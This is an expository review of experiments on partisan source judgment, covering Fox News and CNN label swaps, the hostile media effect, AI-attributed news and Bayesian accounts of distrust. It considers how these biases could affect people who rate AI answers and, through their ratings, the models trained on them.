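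Because real headlines about one story may be too similar for people to choose between them on political grounds, Longmire-Monford and Howard wrote their own about abortion, immigration, gay rights and election integrity. They showed 1,600 people pairs of headlines, one liberal and one conservative. The headlines carried the name of the network that matched their politics, the name of the opposing network, or no name. Both the story's politics and the network's name affected people's choices. Conservatives were more likely to choose a liberal story when it was labeled Fox News, and liberals were more likely to choose a conservative story when it was labeled CNN.

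In two of the experiments, people found the network on their own side more credible, and this statistically accounted for at least some of their preference for its headlines. The analysis can't fully establish that credibility caused the preference, because people who like a network for other reasons may also call it credible.

People may choose to read a Fox News headline because they enjoy Fox News, not because they judge it more accurate. But the contrast with the ratings experiments makes sense, because a small preference matters most when two options are otherwise almost equal. Raters often face such a choice when they compare two similar AI answers. A name that would move an answer's score by a tenth of a point could still change many of their votes.

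### Stories that cut against an outlet's usual slant

The effect of a name also depends on whether the outlet would be expected to run the story. Suppose two outlets report that a tax cut has failed. The first opposes tax cuts, and would report failure with a probability of 90% if the cut had failed and 80% if it hadn't. A reader who began undecided, at 50%, should be only 53% sure that the cut failed after reading its report. The second outlet likes tax cuts, and would report failure with a probability of 50% if the cut had failed and only 5% if it hadn't. If the same reader saw its report instead, they should be 91% sure.

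A report should change a reader's mind more when the ratio of two probabilities is higher: the chance that the outlet would publish the report if it were true, divided by the chance that the outlet would publish it if it were false. An outlet's reluctance to publish a certain kind of story can make that ratio high, even for a reader who distrusts the outlet on most other subjects.

In *Shot by the Messenger*, Baum and Groeling (2008) tested whether people respond this way. They showed 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles a video about domestic surveillance and a web article about the war in Iraq. In both, members of Congress praised or criticized President Bush, a Republican. They attributed identical versions of the reports to CNN or Fox News, and asked the students whether they approved of how Bush was handling national security.

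They then compared reports that went against the network's perceived politics with reports that served them. When a report went against those politics, their statistical model estimated a 47% chance that a participant would disapprove of Bush after praise on a liberal network and a 77% chance after criticism on a conservative one. When a report served those politics, the difference between praise and criticism was small and not statistically significant. The same reputation that makes people discount a network's usual message can therefore make an unexpected message more persuasive.

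Participants were also 12 percentage points more likely to criticize the balance of reports that attacked Bush if they considered the network liberal than if they considered it conservative.

This evidence is harder to interpret than the results of a simple label swap. Baum and Groeling assigned the network's name at random, but participants decided for themselves how liberal or conservative each network was. Someone who thinks CNN is far to the left may differ in other ways from someone who thinks it is neutral, and statistical controls may not remove all of those differences. The main outcome was also approval of Bush, which only indirectly measures how credible people found the reports.

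*What's in a Label?* (2020) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with partisan news brands and partisan stories. People found a story more credible when its political perspective didn't match the brand's. Clayton and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Adam Berinsky on false rumors about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. Corrections worked best when they came from a Republican, whom people would have expected to oppose the law.

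If people who rate AI answers respond similarly, the best source for winning over skeptics depends on the answer's conclusion. A Republican who doubts that a tax on the wealthy would raise much money might be more impressed by a Fox News article saying it would than by a similar New York Times article. A developer who learned only that Republicans like Fox News citations would miss that the same citation could carry different weight in different answers.

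### Labels that name an AI system

Recent experiments have added AI to the list of possible sources. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts, each with a news headline. They varied the outlet among Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News and a fictitious "AI News", which they told participants published news generated without human intervention. Separately, they varied the article's stated author (a named human, AI or none), the headline's topic and political slant, and the number of likes and comments.

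Half of the participants chose the post they found more trustworthy in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would prefer to read. For each kind of outlet, the table gives the percentage of its posts that participants chose. This would be 50% if the outlet made no difference.

| Outlet | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
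| Partisan outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |

People therefore trusted AI News about as little as a network from the opposing side. This held for divisive topics such as abortion and less divisive ones such as infrastructure. Posts that named a human author were also 11 percentage points more likely than posts that named an AI author to be chosen as the more trustworthy.

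The figures in the table don't completely isolate the effect of the outlet's name. To keep the posts realistic, Zoizner and colleagues never gave Fox News a headline that favored Democrats or MSNBC one that favored Republicans, and never gave AI News a human author. Participants disliked headlines that favored the other side, and networks on their own side never carried them. Those networks' 23-point advantage in trust over AI News fell to 15 points once the analysis accounted for the posts' other features. Because of the restriction on headlines, the experiment also couldn't test whether a story gains credibility when it goes against its outlet's politics.

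Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, varied only the stated author and named no publishers. They asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how logical 32 comments were. The comments responded to news articles about politically neutral topics, and half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same author label on every comment: human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance, or no information about the author.

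Labels hardly affected ratings of the sound comments, but they had a large effect on the flawed ones. Flawed comments averaged 3.35 when people thought a human had written them and 3.37 when they thought a human had written them with AI assistance. They averaged 2.53 with the AI label, 2.59 with the label for AI with human assistance, and 2.40 with no label. Compared with no label, naming a human as the author, with or without AI assistance, made people more forgiving of bad arguments, while the AI label didn't make them harsher.

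People who saw those two labels also finished sooner, taking 25 minutes on average instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues suggest that they relied more on quick impressions. If a trusted publisher's name has the same effect on raters, it could make them less likely to notice faulty reasoning in an answer, in addition to slightly raising the score of every answer that cites it.

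## Seeing hostile bias in neutral coverage

In the label-swap experiments, people judged a report partly by the name on it. Partisans on opposite sides can also both object to a balanced report because each side thinks it favors the other. This hostile media effect could lead raters on both sides to mark down an even-handed AI answer.

### The Beirut broadcasts

Vallone, Ross and Lepper first looked for the effect in American elections, with mixed results, which they reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). Three days before the 1980 presidential election, they telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their candidate. But when the researchers later asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles, the supporters showed no general tendency to see hostile bias.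 The election was over by then, and few participants felt strongly about either candidate.

The researchers found a more divisive issue in September 1982, when Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, soon after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city. Over the following weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, including members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Sixty-eight called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

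All of them watched the same 36 minutes of television news, made up of six segments from NBC, ABC and CBS. Most watched in small groups that mixed the two sides. The table shows the average answers they gave afterward.

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
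| Share of references to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The pro-Israeli students thought the programs blamed Israel where they would have excused another country, and focused too much on Israel's role. The pro-Arab students thought the programs made excuses for Israel and said too little about its role. Each group also thought the editors personally favored the other side.

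The broadcasts can't have been slanted both for and against Israel overall, so at least one side was wrong. The experiment doesn't establish which, because Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fairness. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, which might suggest that the coverage leaned against Israel. But only the neutral students who knew little about the conflict saw such a bias. Those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave answers roughly midway between the two sides.

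In both partisan groups, students who rated their own knowledge more highly saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41). These students also tended to be more emotionally involved, which makes the two influences hard to separate, although knowledge was the better predictor. A developer who hires raters for their expertise on a contested topic may therefore get people who are especially quick to see an answer as hostile to their side.

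### How this fits with biased assimilation

The Beirut result looks like the opposite of biased assimilation. In the death penalty experiment, which Ross and Lepper had also helped to run, partisans read mixed evidence and found support for their own side. Here, partisans watched mixed coverage and found hostility. Vallone and colleagues argue that biased assimilation can actually produce the hostile media effect. For someone who supports a tax, it might happen like this:

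1. Over the years, the supporter accepts studies that favor the tax and finds flaws in studies that don't.
2. They come to believe that 80% of the sound evidence favors the tax.
3. They read a newspaper article that gives each side half the space.
4. They conclude that the article is biased, because it has left out much of the case for the tax and made room for weak studies against it.

An opponent who believes that 80% of the sound evidence goes against the tax will object to the same article for the opposite reason. The two could agree completely about what the article contains and still disagree about which side it favors, because each compares it with what they believe is true.

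The experiments also measured different judgments. Lord and colleagues asked how good each study was, whereas Vallone and colleagues asked which side a whole set of broadcasts favored. A reader can find the half of an article that agrees with them excellent and still resent the other half.

### Three explanations for what partisans perceive

Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms for the effect:

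- **Selective recall:** Partisans remember the passages that hurt their side better than the passages that help it.
- **Selective categorization:** Partisans remember the same passages but classify them differently. If an article says that economists disagree about how much a tax would raise, a supporter may count the sentence as an attack on the tax, while an opponent counts it as a way of playing down the tax's failure.
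- **Different standards:** Partisans agree on what the article contains and which side each passage helps, but disagree about which passages deserved to be in it. This is the mechanism in the example of the 80% believers.

The Beirut experiment provides evidence for different standards. After Vallone and colleagues statistically adjusted for how favorable each student thought the content was, the two sides still disagreed about how biased it was.

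But different standards can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides also disagreed about the content. The pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favorable, and the pro-Israeli students thought only 16% were. They may have remembered different references or classified the same ones differently. We can't tell which, because the students estimated percentages and didn't list the references they had in mind.

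Vallone and colleagues doubted that the students were merely labeling the same facts differently. They pointed out that each side expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against it, even though partisans would presumably prefer to think that neutral viewers would see the truth. But this doesn't rule out categorization, because someone who classifies a passage as damaging to Israel will expect it to make other people think worse of Israel.

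Later research has favored categorization. Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media* cites a 2004 study by Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart for the view that opposing partisans notice and recall the same content but label it differently. Other experiments also count against selective recall, because partisans in them saw hostile bias even though they remembered more of the passages that favored their side.

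If categorization is the main mechanism, asking raters to highlight the passages they consider biased in an AI answer may not settle their disagreement. A Democrat and a Republican could both highlight the same sentence, each as evidence that the answer favors the other side.

### The same text as a news article and as a student essay

Readers have as much reason to check a balanced student essay for accuracy as they do a newspaper article. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, tested whether partisans object to both. Their participants were on opposite sides of the dispute over genetically modified food, and included researchers who favored biotechnology and members of a food cooperative that opposed it. Everyone read the same information, but some believed it came from a national newspaper and others believed it was a college student's essay (UW-Madison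 College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*).

Neutral readers considered the newspaper version balanced, while partisans on each side thought it favored the other side. This disagreement disappeared among people who thought they were reading a student essay. On some measures it reversed, and partisans saw the essay as favorable to their own view, as biased assimilation would predict. The same text can therefore produce either pattern, depending on where people think it came from.

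Gunther and Schmitt attributed the difference to perceived reach, meaning how many other people a reader thinks will see the text. People tend to believe that the media influence others more than themselves (the third-person effect). A partisan who reads a newspaper article may therefore worry that it will mislead less informed readers, and look for passages that could do so. The same partisan would not have this worry about an essay that only a teacher will read.

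A student essay differs from a newspaper article in more than its audience, though. A student has no reputation for political bias, while many partisans already believe that journalists are against them. Gunther and Liebhart (2006) tried to separate these influences by varying both the author and the setting. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, calculated the gap between opposing partisans in each of their four conditions. The gap was 0.50 and 0.55 standard deviations in the two conditions that implied a wide audience, and 0.02 and −0.16 in the two that implied a narrow one. These figures favor the explanation based on reach, but another team that reviewed the experiment emphasized the author, noting that the effect was strong when the author was a journalist and absent when the author was a student.

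An AI answer is hard to group with either the newspaper or the essay, because a chatbot writes it for one person but millions of people may ask the same question. A rater also knows that the developer will use the rating to shape a product for all of them. A rater who thinks about that audience may look for hostile passages that an ordinary user would ignore.

### How large the effect is

In 2011, Hansen and Kim pooled 34 studies of the hostile media effect and found an average correlation of 0.296 (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.367). If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 67% of the time, a randomly chosen partisan would rate the coverage as more favorable to the other side than a randomly chosen member of that side would. The effect was larger among people more involved with the issue, but it also occurred among those who weren't very involved. It didn't differ detectably between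 newspapers and television.

Krismer criticized this analysis for combining experiments with surveys about the news in general. Survey respondents may be thinking of different outlets, so a side that complains of hostile coverage could be right about the coverage it sees. Krismer's own analysis included only experiments in which both sides judged the same material and could say which way it leaned. Across 46 results from 23 studies, the average gap was 0.67 standard deviations (0.42 to 0.93), which corresponds to about 68%. The two analyses shared only 12 studies, so their close agreement makes the size of the gap fairly credible.

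The gap in the Beirut experiment was 2.24 standard deviations, the largest of the 46. The participants were students with strong views on a recent massacre, and some belonged to campaigning groups, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical rater would react to an answer about tax policy.

More recent experiments have also tended to find smaller effects. The Beirut result alone doesn't explain this, since four of the five results from 2001 and 2002 were above 1 standard deviation, compared with only one of those published from 2008 onward. Krismer didn't establish the cause, which could be changes in the issues, participants or methods. The usual tests showed no sign that researchers had left weak results unpublished. However, these tests are not very informative here, because many of the 46 figures came from secondary measures that wouldn't have affected whether a journal accepted the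 study.

Krismer found little support for the factors researchers had expected to matter. The table shows the average gap, in standard deviations, for each group of results.

| Type of experiment | Average gap | 95% confidence interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text seemed to have a wide audience | 0.71 | 0.45 to 0.96 | 41 |
| Text seemed to have a narrow audience | 0.20 | −0.31 to 0.72 | 5 |
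| Included only people with clear views | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.94 | 34 |
| Did not screen people in this way | 0.81 | 0.39 to 1.23 | 12 |

The difference by audience is in the direction Gunther and Schmitt predicted. It was not statistically significant after Krismer corrected for testing several factors, but the analysis had only five results for narrow audiences and could easily have missed a real difference. The comparison by strength of views is a poor test of involvement because studies that didn't screen participants may still have included many who cared deeply about the issue.

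### When both sides agree on the direction of a slant

Few real articles are perfectly neutral. In 2001, Gunther and colleagues proposed a relative version of the hostile media effect, which applies when opposing partisans agree on which way a report leans but not on how far. For example, if an article spent somewhat more space on the costs of a tax than on its benefits, opponents of the tax would call the article slightly critical, while supporters would call it an unfair attack.

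Krismer found an average gap of 0.35 standard deviations in results that fit this relative version, compared with 0.83 in results where the two sides disagreed about the direction of the bias. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, and the way Krismer sorted the results would tend to produce such a difference whatever caused the gaps. Krismer grouped results by whether the two sides' average ratings fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint, and averages that are far apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of it.

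Because of the relative effect, people can miss a slant they like. If an AI answer leans mildly to the left, Democrats may consider it neutral while Republicans consider it strongly biased. A developer whose raters were mostly Democrats would have little warning that the answer leaned left.

People may also be reacting to the content more than to the outlet. In Kaufhold (2024), 1,332 Americans, most of them Democrats or Republicans, saw news sources and partisan content from Fox News and MSNBC. Partisans considered the other side's content hostile, but not its outlets. This contrasts with the surveys in which large majorities of partisans distrust the other side's network, perhaps because people can distrust a network without considering it hostile.

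Who people talk to may affect how hostile the other side's news seems. *Social media news use and polarized partisan perceptions* (2025) reports that political discussion with like-minded people is associated with a wider gap between how hostile people find opposing and friendly outlets, while discussion with people who disagree is associated with a narrower one. The association may instead arise because people who see the other side's news as less hostile are more willing to talk to its audience.

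### Naive realism

Lee Ross, one of the three researchers behind the Beirut experiment, later worked with colleagues on a broader explanation they called naive realism. In this account, people believe they see the world objectively and expect reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they conclude the person must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

A partisan who considers a report wrong is unlikely to think that television editors who cover the conflict every day are uninformed or irrational, so bias is the obvious explanation. This may be why the students in the Beirut experiment inferred that the editors sympathized with the other side.

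Lepper and Wei (2016), in *The Hostile Media Effects*, compare judging news coverage to judging other drivers' speed. Each driver thinks their own speed is best for the traffic and the road. Someone driving at a moderate speed therefore seems too slow to fast drivers and too fast to slow ones, just as a balanced report seems too conservative to liberals and too liberal to conservatives.

Naive realism explains why partisans can complain sincerely about a fair report. Vallone and colleagues considered this important because people often assume that such complaints are just a tactic to win better coverage. But naive realism doesn't explain why partisans don't make the same complaint about a student essay, since a student who gives both sides equal weight also disagrees with them. That result needs another explanation, such as perceived reach or a prior belief that the media are hostile.

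### When the author is an AI system

Partisans who suspect journalists of taking sides might be less suspicious of an AI author. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, 2025) reports two American experiments, with 408 and 789 people, that tested this idea. Everyone read the same USA Today article on gun regulation, with three arguments for it and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI system called JAMIE, or both. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about the author's bias, such as that the author opposed gun regulation.

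Naming the AI system instead of the journalist as the author lowered perceived hostile bias by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Naming both as authors had no significant overall effect, perhaps because people thought the journalist could still select whatever suited them from the AI system's work.

The AI byline most affected people with negative attitudes toward AI, lowering their bias ratings by 0.80 and 0.71 points. It had no detectable effect on people with positive attitudes. Huh and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that skeptics were impressed because they hadn't expected an AI system to write such a professional article. If so, the benefit may fade as people get used to good AI writing. The researchers ran both experiments in late 2022 and excluded about a fifth of recruits, mostly for failing to identify the author, so the results apply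 to readers who notice bylines.

These results don't mean that people trust AI authors more. In the experiment by Zoizner and colleagues, people trusted an "AI News" outlet about as little as a network from the opposing side. A reader can believe that an AI system has no political motive and still doubt that it gets the facts right.

People may also think that an AI system has a side, particularly if they associate it with a rival country. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) examines this possibility in China, using climate misinformation framed as a geopolitical issue. The experiment compares corrections from foreign and domestic AI chatbots, varies whether the chatbot discloses its evidence, and includes a control group. A hostile AI perception would mean that people consider the foreign chatbot's corrections more slanted against their side. Varying disclosure tests whether a foreign chatbot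 can overcome that suspicion by showing its evidence, or whether people judge the evidence by its source as well.

### Even-handed answers in a rating task

Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate three answers about a tax from 1 to 7. Each party thinks the balanced answer favors the other, so both give it a 3. Democrats give the left-leaning answer a 6 and Republicans give it a 1, for an average of 3.5. The right-leaning answer also averages 3.5, with the ratings reversed. The balanced answer therefore has the lowest average, although neither party rated it lowest.

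The balanced answer would do somewhat better in pairwise comparisons. Between the balanced answer and the left-leaning one, Democrats would pick the left-leaning answer and Republicans the balanced one, so the vote would be tied if there were equal numbers of each. But if 60% of the raters were Democrats, the left-leaning answer would win 60% of the votes. The balanced answer would then win only against the right-leaning one, and training on these votes would push the model to the left.

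These numbers are based on a strong hostile media effect, which may be unusual for AI answers. Large studies have found that people on both sides can approve of balanced answers. The risk is probably greatest when raters care intensely about the issue, as in the Beirut experiment, and when they are thinking about how an answer might influence others.

Low ratings from both sides are also hard to interpret. Ron Seely, a newspaper journalist, told the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences that environmental groups and utilities had both complained to him about the same article on mercury emissions, and that he feels he has done his job if both sides complain. But both sides will also complain about a badly researched article. A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell whether an answer scored poorly because it was fair or because it was bad.

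## Telling motivated judgment from reasonable distrust

In many of the experiments so far, people trusted a source less when it contradicted them, which is not in itself irrational. If a stranger says that Madrid is the capital of Portugal, most people will doubt the stranger's knowledge of geography, even though they have no preference about which city is the capital. The same reasoning applies to disputed political claims, but people start with different beliefs about those claims and so reach different conclusions about the source.

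### Distrust without a motive

Suppose two readers see an unfamiliar website claim that a tax on the wealthy would raise a lot of money. Neither cares whether this is true, but they have read different things about taxes, so one thinks it 90% likely and the other 10%. Both give the site a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable site is right about such claims 90% of the time. An unreliable site reports at random, so it would make the claim half the time whether or not the claim was true.

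Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives each reader's new opinion of the site. A reliable site might make the claim because the claim is true, or it might make the claim by mistake when the claim is false. The first row of the table shows the combined probability of these two cases.

| Step | Reader who gave the claim 90% | Reader who gave the claim 10% |
|---|---|---|
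| Chance that a reliable site would make the claim | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Chance that an unreliable site would make the claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the site is reliable and makes the claim | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| Chance that the site is unreliable and makes the claim | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Chance that the site is reliable, now that it has made the claim | 0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 0.25) = 0.62 | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26 |

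The readers agreed about the site before they read it, but after one sentence their estimates of its reliability are 36 percentage points apart. If the site makes five unrelated claims, and the readers disagree about each one as strongly as they did about the tax, the believer will end up 92% sure that the site is reliable, and the skeptic less than 1% sure.

By the same rule, the skeptic's belief that the tax would raise a lot of money still goes up from 10% to 21% after the first claim, because the site might be reliable. So a reasonable person can think worse of a source and move toward its conclusion at the same time. Guess and Coppock found this combination when they repeated the death penalty experiment.

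Bayes' rule covers how to revise beliefs, though, not what to believe at the start. If the skeptic's 10% came from years of dismissing good studies, their distrust of the site follows correctly from a badly formed belief.

### How small biases become lasting distrust

Publishers can take advantage of this way of judging sources. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modeled news outlets whose customers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and can't directly observe an outlet's quality. These customers infer higher quality from reports that match their expectations, so an outlet can improve its reputation by slanting its reports toward what they already believe.

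In the tax example, a site whose readers were all skeptics would have a reputation of 0.26 after making the claim and 0.62 after denying it. Even if its reporters found good evidence for the claim, publishing that evidence would leave the site with the lower reputation. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the readers, who get less information. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of the truth, because an outlet that slanted its reports toward their beliefs would then risk being caught.

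That model doesn't explain why disagreements about sources last for years. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, offer an explanation in which people are almost entirely rational. A person in their model learns about a series of issues, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election, and never finds out the truth about any of them. The person judges a source by how often it agrees with their own reasoning, which is only weakly related to the truth and leans slightly toward one party's position. They know their reasoning is unreliable but assume it doesn't lean either way.

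The model measures a source's accuracy by its correlation with the truth, from 0 for a useless source to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a reader's own reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with the conservative position, and that the conservative position is no more likely to be true than the liberal one. The reader follows these steps to judge an outlet:

1. They observe how strongly the outlet's reports correlate with their own conclusions.
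2. They assume that any correlation exists because both are tracking the truth.
3. They divide the correlation by 0.1, because even a perfect outlet would correlate with their reasoning at only 0.1.

The table applies these steps to three invented outlets. An outlet's lean is its correlation with the conservative position.

| Outlet | True accuracy | Lean | Correlation with the reader's reasoning | Accuracy the reader infers |
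|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Liberal | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.1 |

The conservative reader trusts the conservative outlet more than the much more accurate neutral one and thinks the liberal outlet is nearly worthless. A liberal reader with an equally small bias would make the opposite mistake. If the conservative reader's own reasoning had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the same bias would lead them to infer 0.58 for the conservative outlet and 0.42 for the liberal one, both fairly close to the correct figure. These mistakes therefore come from combining a small bias with a poor ability to work out the truth alone, and most people are in this position on most national issues.

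Gentzkow and colleagues found that seeing every source instead of one can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse, because readers still judge every source with the same biased reasoning. Readers can also become overconfident in that reasoning. These results come from a mathematical model, so they show that small biases could produce large gaps in trust, not that they did so in the United States.

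If the model is roughly right, sorting raters into rational and irrational makes little sense. A rater who scorns Fox News or the New York Times may have reasoned well apart from making one small error many times.

### What the standard experiments can't prove

Experiments on partisan judgment are hard to interpret because motivated judgment and reasonable distrust can produce the same results. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, reviewed research on why Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change. A common explanation is that people reject information that contradicts their existing beliefs. Druckman and McGrath argue that the findings fit equally well with another explanation, that people are trying to be accurate but disagree about which evidence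 is credible.

Someone who has heard for years from people they trust that climate scientists exaggerate will reasonably give less weight to a new report by climate scientists. Someone else might dismiss the same report because they dread higher fuel taxes. An experiment would find that both people dismiss the report, even though their reasons differ.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, trace the problem to two common designs:

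- **Outcome switching:** Researchers describe the same method to everyone but change the result that it produced. The death penalty experiment worked roughly this way.
- **Party cues:** Researchers give everyone the same information but change who endorses it. Label swaps resemble this design when the publishers have political reputations.

Researchers can attribute a difference in ratings to political motivation only if they assume that the change they made affected ratings through motivation alone. Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often violate this assumption. Changing a result from welcome to unwelcome usually also makes it more surprising, and people can reasonably suspect an error in a surprising result. Changing the endorser changes what people can infer about the information's quality.

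This criticism applies only to the explanation for the label-swap results. Democrats who trusted Fox News articles less after learning the source may have believed from experience that the network makes more mistakes. Kahan's experiment on scientists' credentials has the same ambiguity, because someone confident about climate change has some reason to doubt the expertise of a scientist who contradicts them.

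Measuring people's prior beliefs and adjusting for them doesn't fully solve the problem. Researchers would also need to know how likely each person thought the evidence was if the claim were true, and if it were false. Two people who both think a claim has a 30% chance of being true can reasonably react differently to the same news report if they disagree about how often the publisher makes mistakes.

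The critics have shown that these experiments can't prove motivated reasoning, but it may still be present. To test for it, researchers need a situation in which a reasonable person's opinion of the source wouldn't change.

### Messages that should leave trust unchanged

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, created such a situation by building each message around the participant's own guess. One of the questions was about the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The procedure went like this:

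1. The participant gave a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. This is the median of their beliefs.
2. They received a message saying that the true answer was higher than their number, or that it was lower.
3. They knew that the message came from either True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which never did, but not from which one.
4. They estimated the chance that it came from True News, and earned more for accurate estimates.

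Suppose a participant guesses 50 and the message says the answer is higher. True News would send this message if the answer was above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer was below 50. The participant considers each case 50% likely, so the message is equally probable from either source and gives no information about which one sent it. A Bayesian who gave True News a 60% chance before reading the message would still give it 60% afterward.

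This works however partisan the participant is. A Republican who thinks the murder rate soared under Obama will guess a higher number than a Democrat, but each still considers the two possible messages equally likely because their guess already reflects their existing beliefs. The only remaining difference between the messages is that one is better news for the participant's party.

In Thaler's online experiment with about 1,000 Americans, participants' average estimate of the probability that a message came from True News was 9 percentage points higher when the message favored their party than when it favored the other party. Thaler found evidence of motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. The experiment also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, on which nobody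 should prefer one answer. Participants trusted messages on those questions less than messages that favored their party and more than messages that favored the other party.

This bias can make people especially likely to trust false messages. If a Republican's guess about the murder rate is already too high, a message that the rate is even higher than the guess must come from Fake News, but the Republican is more inclined to believe it than a message that the rate is lower. People who have already distorted their beliefs to fit their wishes will then tend to distort them further.

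On this evidence, the bias is real but modest. In the tax example, one unwelcome claim put the two unmotivated readers 36 points apart. The comparison is rough, because the readers' beliefs were extreme and the numbers were invented, but it suggests that much of the partisan gap in a typical experiment could come from differences in belief, with motivation adding a smaller amount.

The conclusion also depends on whether people's guesses were really their medians. Suppose partisans reported guesses that were slightly too moderate, and privately thought there was a 54.5% chance that the truth lay on their party's side of the guess. A Bayesian who considered the two sources equally likely would then put the chance that a message came from True News at 54.5% if it was friendly to their party and 45.5% if it was unfriendly, a difference of 9 points. A small but widespread tendency to report moderate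 guesses could produce the same result. The term "fake news" could also have mattered, because it is a political insult, and some participants may have expected anything with that name to attack their party despite the definition they had read.

### Newer tests with ordinary political information

Another objection is that people don't get news like this in real life. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, include Thaler's experiment among designs that give up realism in order to have a correct answer. They designed a test to work with ordinary arguments and endorsements, based on the order in which people see them.

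A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from two pieces of information regardless of their order, but a motivated person might not. A Democrat who already knows that Democrats support a proposal may ignore an argument against it, while one who reads the argument first doesn't yet have a party position to defend. So if the party's endorsement activates motivated reasoning, it should have more influence when it comes before the argument than after.

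Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democratic politicians in favor and Republicans against, or the reverse. They also showed each participant an argument for or against the proposition and randomized whether the politicians or the argument came first.

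Participants showed all the familiar signs of bias. They rated arguments that matched their existing opinions about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their own party's endorsements affected their support more than twice as much as a favorable argument did. But the endorsements had no more influence when they came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order. Participants also weren't more likely to remember arguments that suited their party. People who simply trusted their own party's judgment would have produced all of these results.

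A second experiment left out the parties and assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading about the proposition, and others learned it afterward. Among those who learned it afterward, people assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against. Among those who learned it before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how people took in the information.

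Little and Nunnari's results don't directly contradict Thaler's, because the experiments tested different things. Thaler asked people whether to trust a message on a subject that already mattered to their party, such as gun laws. Little and Nunnari used propositions without a clear party line, on which participants may have had little to defend. Their order test also can't detect motivated reasoning that shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began. They consider this kind less worrying because people who interpret new information without bias will eventually agree. But in the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, a small, persistent bias is enough to prevent agreement.

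Other recent work suggests that motivation does affect political beliefs, at least in some settings. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans in which moral values influenced factual beliefs. A Bayesian's opinion about what is right shouldn't change their belief about what a policy does. Participants didn't distort their beliefs when given a financial incentive to do so, which suggests that values are a stronger motive than small sums of money. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* bases the conclusion in its title on experiments about the Affordable Care Act that aimed to separate partisan goals from other causes of resistance. This conclusion fits Little and Nunnari's finding that arguing matters.

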